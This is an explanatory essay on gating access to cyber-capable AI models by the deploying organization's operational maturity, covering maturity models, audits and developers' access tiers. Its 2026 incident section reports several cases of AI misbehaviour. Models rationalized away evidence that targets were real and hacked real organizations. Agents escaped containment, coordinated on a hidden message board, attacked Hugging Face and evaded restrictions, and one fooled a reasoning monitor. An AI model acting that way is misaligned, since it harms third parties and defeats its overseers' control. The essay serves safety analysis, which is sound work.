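# Making access to powerful AI depend on the deploying organization's operational maturity

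## What does it mean to make AI access depend on how an organization is run?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, called developers, do not offer every model to every customer. Some models can find software flaws that an attacker could exploit, or help with dangerous biology. A developer may put such a model behind an access gate, which is a condition a customer must meet to get the model or a less restricted version of it. Most gates depend on what the model can do and, increasingly, on who the customer is. A developer could also consider how well the customer runs itself, including whether it supervises the people who use the model, protects its passwords, and notices and fixes problems. An organization that puts a model to use is called a deployer, and how well it runs itself in these ways is called its operational maturity.

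Suppose two hospitals apply for the same restricted model, each wanting to find the security holes in its own patient-record system before criminals do. The developer asks both who used the model last night. Hospital A's head of security checks a log and gives two names, the hours they worked and the manager who approved the job. Hospital B has a single login, which its IT department shares with two contractors, one of whom left in the spring. Hospital B's managers know of no misuse, but they have no way to check whether there has been any.

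The hospitals are invented, but Hospital B's position is probably not rare. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents (programs that act on their own) were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that stands to gain from a high figure, and "AI tools or agents" covers a clerk's chatbot as well as an agent working in the billing system. Even if the true figure were much lower, many hospitals would be unable to answer the question about last night.

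A developer can set conditions on access because most customers never hold the model itself. It runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send requests to it over the internet. Each customer has an account, and its software identifies itself with a key, a long secret string that works like a password. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens requests and answers with separate filters, logs the traffic, caps the number of requests per minute and can suspend an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large vendors and found all of these methods in commercial use. They do not work on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. If five people share a key, the developer's log shows only one customer, and the developer depends on that customer's own records to learn which of them typed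 a request.

### Four things a developer can check

Before granting access, a developer can look at the model, who is asking for it, what they want it for, and the processes of the organization that will use the model. These tests are separate, so an applicant can pass any three and fail the fourth.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards, whoever the customer is. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had held Mythos back because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, then widely released a version in June 2026 with cybersecurity tasks blocked. Although Hospital A has a good name, a good purpose and good logs, it would face the same block as any other user of that version.

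An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", establishes that a customer is who it says it is. A rule may then exclude whole categories of people. That same month, the US government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the limited version. A Canadian engineer on Hospital A's security team would have been barred, even while working on the same task under the same supervision as American colleagues. Anthropic said it had disabled both models for all its customers to comply (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026), which suggests that sorting users individually was not practical at short notice. By June 27, it was restoring Mythos to select organizations with the government's permission (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos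 cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

A trusted-access program is a developer's scheme for giving vetted users a restricted model or one with fewer built-in refusals. Such a program can turn down a well-run company whose identity is beyond doubt because of what the company plans to do with the model. OpenAI, for example, limits Daybreak Trusted Access to approved internal work and sends companies with customer-facing plans to a separate partner program, so a security company that wanted to build a less restricted model into a product for its clients would not qualify. Purpose is hard to check because the work is dual use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may plan to patch the code or to break into it, and the request is the same in both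 cases. The developer therefore has to ask about purpose, and OpenAI has applicants supply details of their professional use along with identification.

Hospital B fails on processes. It is a real hospital, it is allowed to have the model, and its purpose is honest, but it cannot ensure that all of this stays true. The developer can use an identity check to confirm who signed the application in March. Whether the same people are using the model in September depends on how the hospital handles access when somebody leaves.

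### Operational maturity

Operational maturity is how reliably an organization carries out the processes that keep a powerful tool safe. These include security, supervision, vetting staff, handling incidents and fixing the problems they reveal. For example, if 200 people leave a hospital in a year, the hospital is mature at closing accounts if it closed 198 of theirs on the day they left, but not if it closed only 120, however good its written policy is. The count has to include nights, staff shortages and attacks in progress, because that is when people skip steps and when skipping one does the most harm.

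An organization can be mature in one process and immature in another. A hospital may account for every vial of morphine but lose track of its logins, and a single overall score would hide this. Operational maturity is also different from technical sophistication. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026) uses the same phrase for an organization's ability to manage an AI system through its whole life, and grades it on a scale borrowed from Microsoft. The scale runs from 0, where staff run scripts by hand and nobody tracks how the model performs, to 4, where retraining and deployment are automatic. A company at level 4 could still fail to cancel a contractor's key after the contractor leaves.

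The practice of grading organizations by their processes comes from manufacturing and software. Philip Crosby's book *Quality Is Free* (1979) contained a grid of five stages through which companies take up quality practices. Watts Humphrey adopted it at IBM and in 1986 moved to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to IBM's *A Brief History of the CMM*. The institute existed to improve the software that the US Department of Defense relied on, and the department wanted a way to judge the groups that wrote it. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, answered with five levels:

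1. Initial: work is ad hoc. Written procedures may exist, but management has no means of making sure that anyone follows them.
2. Repeatable: managers control commitments, costs, schedules and changes, so the group can do again what it has done before.
3. Defined: the organization has set out its process task by task, with conditions for starting and finishing each task, and will probably keep to it in a crisis.
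4. Managed: the organization measures the cost and quality of each step and keeps the data.
5. Optimized: the organization uses those data to find the weakest steps and repair them.

Two of Humphrey's remarks about software groups apply directly to AI. The first is that you can tell whether a group is at the bottom level by watching it in a crisis. If it drops its procedures and goes back to writing code and testing it, it never really worked by those procedures. The second is about groups at the repeatable level, which are competent because they have done similar jobs before. A new tool takes away the experience they rely on, so Humphrey thought it "even possible for a new technology to do more harm than good". A hospital whose experienced staff manage well by habit is in much the same position when it receives an AI agent.

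The early evidence for Humphrey's maturity levels was thin. His colleagues had tried them on some 35 projects in ten organizations and found that they fit reasonably well, but this did not show that groups at higher levels do better work. The Software Engineering Institute went on to publish version 1.1 of its Capability Maturity Model in 1993. The levels were built around cost, schedule and product quality, not harm to outsiders, and a group can do something unsafe in an entirely predictable way. The distinction between a procedure and a practice still applies to AI, and perhaps the order of the steps does too, since an organization has to define a process before it can measure it.

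A Florida case shows how an organization's practice can fall short of its procedures. Memorial Healthcare System, a nonprofit with six hospitals, paid the US Department of Health and Human Services $5.5 million to settle potential violations of federal health-privacy rules, according to the department's announcement, *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). Memorial had policies on who could see patient records, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Yet somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, and nobody noticed. Healthcare Dive quoted the department as saying the breach affected 80,000 people. Memorial could truthfully have said it had an access policy, but it did not regularly check who was logging in.

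Having a control is different from operating it consistently, and both are different from safety culture, which is what people do when no procedure applies and no one is checking. Suppose a night nurse sees an AI agent opening charts that nobody asked for. Safety culture affects whether the nurse reports it and whether the ward manager treats the report as useful or as a nuisance. A hospital can review every log on schedule and still teach its staff to keep quiet, while a small clinic with no logs can have staff who would report anything. Culture probably affects how long good practice lasts, but it leaves fewer records than a login does and is harder for an outsider to see. Operational maturity here means operating controls consistently, which doesn't guarantee a good safety culture.

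### Attestation, certification and process audit

Humphrey warned that process data become unreliable when managers use them to judge people or teams rather than to improve the process, because few people report accurately on their own performance. An access gate puts applicants in the same position, since they are being judged and want access. How much this distorts the data depends on who does the reporting.

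In the weakest arrangement, the applicant itself judges whether it meets a requirement and signs a statement, called an attestation, that it does. This takes little time or money, and the developer learns what the signatory believes or is willing to sign. Hospital B's IT director might attest in good faith that the hospital controls access to its systems while thinking of the written policy. Much of an attestation's weight comes from the consequences for the signatory if it is false.

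In certification, an independent body assesses the organization and states that it meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. But the certificate shows the developer only a pass, a date and a scope, and the scope may not include the department that will use the model. The standard may also barely cover the risk at issue, because it was written for other purposes.

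A process audit is an outside examination of how an organization works, based on records, interviews and tests. The auditor might pick thirty people who left last year and check when each person's account was closed, or arrive unannounced and ask who used the model last night. Certifiers do some of this too, but an audit report can give the developer details of the failures as well as the verdict, and the auditor can choose questions that suit the tool. A SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, is closer to this kind of audit than a certificate is.

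Developers already mix these kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company that applies for the tier covering simulated attacks attests that it replaces its keys at least every seven days and runs background checks. If it has its own testing team, it can offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report as part of the proof that it has a security program. Evidence is ranked from attestation up to audit by how much it lets an outsider see. Whether seeing more lets anyone predict safe conduct is a harder, empirical question.

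### History: from staged release to vetted tiers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, having found little sign of misuse along the way. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Public access depended only on the model, so on any given date each version was either open to the whole public or closed to it.

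OpenAI treated four research partners differently. It gave them the model itself, or a secure way to draw text from it, under agreements that limited each partner to approved uses, forbade passing the model on and required a progress report every four weeks. These agreements already involved a check on identity and purpose, but the published summary includes no term on how a partner must guard its copy, although Solaiman and colleagues recognized that every added partner raised the odds of a hack or a leak. In 2022, for example, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the files later, but the files leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

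Shevlane (2022) named the alternative in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model in limited ways without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. In Shevlane's view, GPT-2 did not qualify because model size was a crude way to control use and the developer could not control what people did with the files afterwards. GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted from 2020, did qualify. OpenAI approved its users, classified uses as generally safe, forbidden or needing a case-by-case decision, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

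Shevlane wanted to prevent unintended harm as well as deliberate misuse, and the paper raised the possibility of separate tiers of access for different kinds of user. But most of its controls depend on who is asking for access and for what purpose. The control closest to a test of the customer's own conduct was a rule that companies building applications on GPT-3 had to meet certain safety standards. Shevlane also addressed the objection that these controls concentrate power in developers, replying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead.

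AI companies introduced tiers of access for vetted users in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. On February 5 OpenAI began piloting what it called an "identity and trust-based framework" for security work. In April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, while OpenAI added tiers in which stricter verification unlocked more capable tools, up to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Both companies were weighing the same risk, but OpenAI chose a longer list of users with more checks. By October 6 Anthropic had replaced its single level of verified access with three, and individuals could apply only for the lowest. By then its conditions also covered security practices, such as how often an applicant changed its keys, in addition to who the applicant was and what it wanted to do.

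## Why would the organization matter as well as the model?

Anthropic asks some applicants how often they replace their keys. Their answers tell it nothing about what its models can do, and not much about whether an applicant is honest. The question makes sense only if the way an organization works affects how much harm a model does there. Spelled out, the argument for asking is this:

1. The same model causes more harm in some organizations' hands than in others'.
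2. Part of that difference comes from the organizations' processes, rather than from their intentions or their line of work.
3. An outsider can observe those processes before the organization gets the model.
4. The developer can withhold the model, and withholding it prevents the harm.
5. So a developer can reduce harm by making access depend on an organization's processes.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because a developer could also reduce harm by giving the model to nobody. Anyone who thinks developers *should* restrict access in this way also needs the premise that preventing the harm is worth more than the good the refused organizations would have done.

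The same model does more harm in some hands than in others. This is the easiest premise to defend, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something close to an experiment on it. After its agents attacked another company in July, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while working on hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. Only the software and instructions changed, and an organization chooses both. The effect may be much smaller elsewhere, because this figure is a best case and OpenAI designed the test after the attack.

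Biology supports the premise in a different way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can act directly on computer systems, but harm in biology requires someone to acquire materials, get access to equipment and carry out the work. The same answer from a model is therefore far more dangerous in a well-stocked laboratory than in an office. But that difference comes from the materials and equipment, and it would remain if both places were equally well run. Processes matter only if, for example, tracking who ordered what makes one laboratory safer than another with the same materials and equipment.

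### Four routes to harm

How much processes matter depends on how the harm comes about.

- The organization itself intends it. Managers have approved the work, so supervision and log reviews are no obstacle, and a disciplined criminal group is probably more dangerous than a chaotic one. Checks on identity and purpose can help here, as can limits in the model. Maturity does not.
- An insider misuses the model against the organization's wishes. Individual logins, approval for risky jobs and a colleague who reads the logs all make this harder and more likely to come to light. They are weak against a trusted engineer whose ordinary duties look just like the misuse.
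- Somebody outside gets hold of a login or a key. Maturity helps most directly here. An organization that closes accounts promptly leaves fewer logins to steal, and one that replaces its keys every week leaves a thief with a few days of use at most.
- An agent causes an accident. It may delete the wrong records or wander into systems that nobody meant it to touch. Staff can confine the agent, give it only the permissions it needs, watch what it does and stop it. These measures limit the damage even when the fault lies in the model.

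### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. In any year, a weak organization has a 5% chance of having its access stolen, a 10% chance of an accident with an agent, and a 0.1% chance of deliberately misusing the model. For a strong organization, the chances are 0.5%, 2% and 0.1%. Deliberate misuse is equally likely at both because good processes do not make managers honest. The example leaves out insiders, against whom maturity protects only partly.

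To get the expected yearly loss, multiply each chance by the cost of the event and add the results. If every event costs 1, the weak organization's expected loss is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.001, or 0.151, and the strong one's is 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.001, or 0.026. The picture changes when some events cost far more than others:

| Cost of each event | Weak organization | Strong organization | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
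| Every event costs 1 | 0.151 | 0.026 | 83% |
| Deliberate misuse costs 1,000, the others 1 | 1.15 | 1.025 | 11% |
| Deliberate misuse and theft cost 1,000, accidents 1 | 51.1 | about 6 | 88% |

For someone who worries mainly about catastrophe, the value of testing an organization's processes depends on what a thief could do with stolen access before anyone cut it off. A catastrophe is most likely to be deliberate, and maturity does not reduce the expected loss from organizations that mean harm. Those organizations account for nearly all the expected loss in the middle row, so maturity helps little there. In the bottom row, a thief can do as much damage as a malicious customer could, and maturity removes most of the danger.

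The example understates the advantage of strong organizations by assuming that a theft does the same damage at both, although a strong organization would probably notice sooner and so lose less. But it is much too generous to strong organizations in assuming, without evidence, that theft is ten times rarer and accidents five times rarer at them. Those ratios are the premise in dispute, so a calculation that starts from them can't support them.

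### What went wrong in 2026

On the day in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorized access to it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they succeeded partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. They came in through the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic had limited the model to organizations it chose, but choosing them well did not control who else could reach it through a supplier. The episode is good evidence that weak custody lets unauthorized people in, though poor evidence about how much damage follows.

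The failure that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 was less dramatic but more informative about processes. Anthropic had been testing its models on hacking exercises in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The test machines were connected to the internet, though both companies believed they were not. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Models looking for their practice targets broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which, or about one in 23,500, had led to intrusions. The two victims it could reach had not noticed them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

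Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. The companies could have tested every path to the internet before the exercises began, watched the logs while the models worked, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. These are ordinary processes, and Anthropic conceded "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An attestation without a connection test would have been worthless, since both companies would have signed in good faith that the machines were sealed.

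The models were at fault too. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in September it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It then rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results carry over to the real world, but if they do, a better model would reduce the harm from a badly sealed environment by more than half. A well-sealed environment would have kept all three models away from real targets for as long as the seal held.

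In July, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape from a test environment that the company had tested and validated, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and that about 1,200 traded messages on a board they had improvised, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems.

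The weakness in how OpenAI's staff responded to warnings was more visible than the weakness in the isolation. An auditor who examined the isolation in the spring might well have passed it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff decided the tests could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had monitors that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

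Observers disagree about what kind of failure this was. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses missed signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) hold that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Both can be right. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. A customer's good operational practices would not have corrected that, but somebody could still have stopped the tests on June 27.

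An outsider might not have been able to see that weakness in advance, although some of the processes that matter are observable. For example, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An assessor can check whether staff follow that rule by setting off an alert and timing the response. But June 27 was a Saturday, and a drill that staff expect on a Tuesday is weak evidence about their judgment at a weekend. The third premise holds for keys, logins and network connections, but it is less certain for judgment under pressure.

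In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed the models and deployed them in its own tests, so no other company could refuse it access. Outside rules may not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. If conditions on processes make sense for customers, they make at least as much sense for developers, who have the strongest models first and often test them with the safeguards off.

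The organizations that had lapses included a specialist in testing AI security and a leading AI company, and on paper either would probably have looked better run than Hospital B, with its one shared login. A supporter of the gate will say that if these organizations have lapses, hospitals will have them more often. A skeptic will say that an assessor would have admitted both. The incidents don't settle this, because they don't provide failure rates for well-run and badly run organizations to compare. They do establish that processes contribute to harm, but not by how much, and the invented example shows how much depends on the size of that contribution.

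### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The good that a refused organization would have done is harder to estimate than it looks. Finding holes in software has turned out to be the quick part of securing it, yet the usual case for giving defenders a model like Mythos is that they will find the holes in their software before criminals do.

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a public tally. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. The maintainers of 680 projects had received reports of 5,087 flaws, acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about one in eight of those reported. The May 22 tally, preserved by Openwall (2026), showed 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or about one in sixteen. In five and a half months, the share patched doubled, but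 the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

These counts are rough. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared an earlier version of the tally with the detailed ledger behind it and found 421 patched flaws in one and 202 in the other. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Some of the backlog is therefore less alarming than its length suggests.

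Anthropic attributes the delay to limited human capacity to sort and report the findings and to design and deploy patches. Where that capacity exists, the benefit is large. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are a developer's descriptions of its own partners, and a large company differs from a volunteer project in more than its processes. The maintainers also weren't running the model themselves, because Anthropic did the searching and sent them the results. Even so, 5,087 reports had led to only 629 patches, which suggests that a better search tool is not what most defenders lack.

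Denying a powerful model to a poorly run organization sacrifices less security than it first appears, because an organization that cannot keep track of its logins may also be slow to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. An attacker could also steal the list of unfixed vulnerabilities. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue on similar grounds that developers should phase in access to match defenders' readiness, since releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them adds to later costs and risks.

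But refusing access can still do harm. Suppose, to continue the invented example with every loss at 1, that fixing what the model finds prevents 0.1 in losses a year at the weak organization. Its expected loss from having access is 0.151, so refusing it does slightly more good than harm. If the fixes prevent 0.2, refusing it does more harm than good. Hospital B may fix only a tenth of its security holes, but those fixes help protect patients' records, and criminals may be the only others looking for the holes.

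### Attackers who never apply

A skeptic can fairly object that requiring organizations to show how they manage their keys, for example, burdens the wrong people. Such conditions affect only those who apply for access. Most applicants are harmless, and a ransomware gang will not apply.

The objection is sound for deliberate misuse, as the middle row of the table shows, but it overlooks people who get in through an organization that already has access. The people in the Discord chat did not need Anthropic's approval because they got in through a contractor's environment. An attacker who cannot get a restricted model by asking for it can look for the most careless organization that has it, and every organization the developer admits adds a possible target. How well customers guard their access therefore matters most for keeping out people who would never apply.

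Checking an organization's processes therefore cannot replace an identity check. Without the identity check, a patient attacker could set up a well-run company, keep excellent logs and pass.

### Models that anyone can download

Withholding a model prevents harm only until people can get an equivalent elsewhere, and open-weight models catch up with restricted ones within months. In the latest estimate for cybersecurity, published on October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability.

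Other estimates fall in a similar range. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The previous GLM model was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on a long simulated attack. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, matched that model's hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier. Across all abilities, Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026, while CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The October figure is higher than the low end of July's, but the two come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap is widening.

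The lag between open-weight and closed models could also change. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this caution. It found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, tested in the summer, was significantly below the newest closed models.

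If six to seven months is right, restricting access to a model released in December 2026 will keep its hacking abilities scarce until June or July 2027. After that, refusing an applicant no longer keeps those abilities from anyone, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that has them. If an open-weight model would let a thief or a malicious customer do nine-tenths of the damage anyway, theft and deliberate misuse of the restricted model would each add 100 to the world's losses in the bottom row of the table, rather than 1,000. The strong organization's advantage over the weak one would then shrink from about 45 to about 4.6.

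Restricting access therefore gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. Between May 22 and November 2, a little less than one such lag, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws by Anthropic's count, a small fraction of those reported to them. A developer that wants defenders to use the head start well has a reason to begin with organizations that can fix flaws quickly, which also depends on how they are run. Speed matters more as open models improve. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

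Accidents need separate treatment because refusing access may not prevent them. If a developer turns Hospital B away, the hospital can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, with the same shared login and no developer monitoring the traffic. It would also save money, since AISI estimated that a run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models it compared. The safeguards would be weaker, as CAISI found that those of GLM-5.2 allow help with developing attacks. The hospital might do some good with the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face has AI specialists, and if a badly run hospital is refused access, the risk could continue where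 nobody outside can see it.

### Safeguards that cover every user

One argument for putting all the effort into the model is that when a developer improves its filters, it protects every customer at once, including those it has never heard of, whereas it has to audit organizations one by one.

The 2026 incidents support this objection. Anthropic's models had been running without the filters it puts on its released products, and it later found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI similarly found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. So for a customer using a model with its safeguards on, asking about staff vetting and incident drills probably adds little, and a developer would do better to spend the money on filters.

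Trusted-access programs exist because the developer's filters also block legitimate work. A hospital that wants to know whether a hole in its records system is exploitable has to try to exploit it, and a filter that blocks attacks will block that test. Once the developer relaxes the filter, the customer's own controls have to prevent more of the harm. Filters can also fail. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as a simulation. And no filter on requests can detect that the person sending them has left the company.

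Anthropic already draws roughly this distinction. Since August it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should keep the environment off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation, state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, and run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic says it follows the same practices. Customers who use Fable 5 with its safeguards on are exempt. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was still working out companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without those safeguards.

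## What do AI companies now require of the organizations they admit?

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published lists of what an organization must do before it can use their less restricted models. Both ask a good deal about how applicants operate but check much less of it, and their methods of checking vary by requirement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both considered applicants' security practices before the cybersecurity programs of 2026. In 2025, Anthropic let some users work without its filters after a manual review that covered their information security practices. An early life-science program at OpenAI considered applicants' biosafety and security controls. Manual review works when there are few customers, but the number of customers admitted grew in 2026.

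### From Project Glasswing to an application form

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a partnership to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits.

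Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, with more from energy, water and health care, and that they had to meet its security criteria. In August, Anthropic was still expanding the program, now focusing on those who protected critical infrastructure and met "strict security control requirements" (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The post does not list those requirements.

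Meanwhile, a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, had been giving vetted security teams the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, but not Mythos. On October 6, Anthropic combined the two. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members move into the highest tier. Other organizations that want the same access fill in a form and can read most of the conditions beforehand. On November 30, Anthropic opened the program to security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's cloud for government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

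Some of Glasswing's members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, yet on October 8 Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a newer count by Garrity, who found only 217 fixed flaws after seven months. Garrity counted what Anthropic disclosed publicly, so the figure excludes any flaws that partners quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic had picked partners for the importance of their software and, later, for their security controls, but neither is much evidence of how fast an organization fixes flaws. The new program's published conditions also don't address how long an applicant takes to fix the flaws it finds.

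### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, though anyone can use them to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. A team needs the program when the safeguards interfere with its work, such as when it must prove that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic lists the conditions on a help page dated October 6, with later additions for Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series.

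Defense Access, the lowest tier, lets people who protect systems investigate break-ins, take malicious software apart and test whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organizations can both apply, and organizations have no default limit on users. An organization must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. It must also attest that it replaces its keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days.

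Both conditions become stricter on December 15, 2026. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine site, because a thief with a fake login page can collect a password and phone code and pass both to the real site within seconds. It will also stop accepting long-lived keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, which gives the customer's software a temporary pass from the customer's own identity system each time it needs one. A contractor who leaves with a copied key may now have up to a week to use it, but temporary passes would leave no long-lived key to copy.

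Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with permission. A red team plays the part of an attacker against its own organization or a client, and a penetration test is a narrower exercise of the same sort. Members of this tier may write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organizations can apply, with up to 75 users. They must attest to phishing-resistant authentication and weekly key replacement, and to four further controls:

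- Staff use accounts on the company's own email domain, so the company can close them.
- They work on devices that the organization controls.
- Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses those machines can reach. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular wrongly believed in July that they had sealed their test machines off in just this way.
- The organization runs background checks on the people involved.

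Anthropic's target for these reviews is two weeks, but heavy demand has made them slower.

Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers the most dangerous authorized testing, such as attacks on flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that move money between banks. Operating a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organization, because most people who defend one don't need this tier. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. They attest to everything required in the tier below, plus malware protection on their devices and single sign-on, which puts all work tools behind one company login so that the IT department can cut off a person's access in one step. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no target time.

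Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Letting the developer watch

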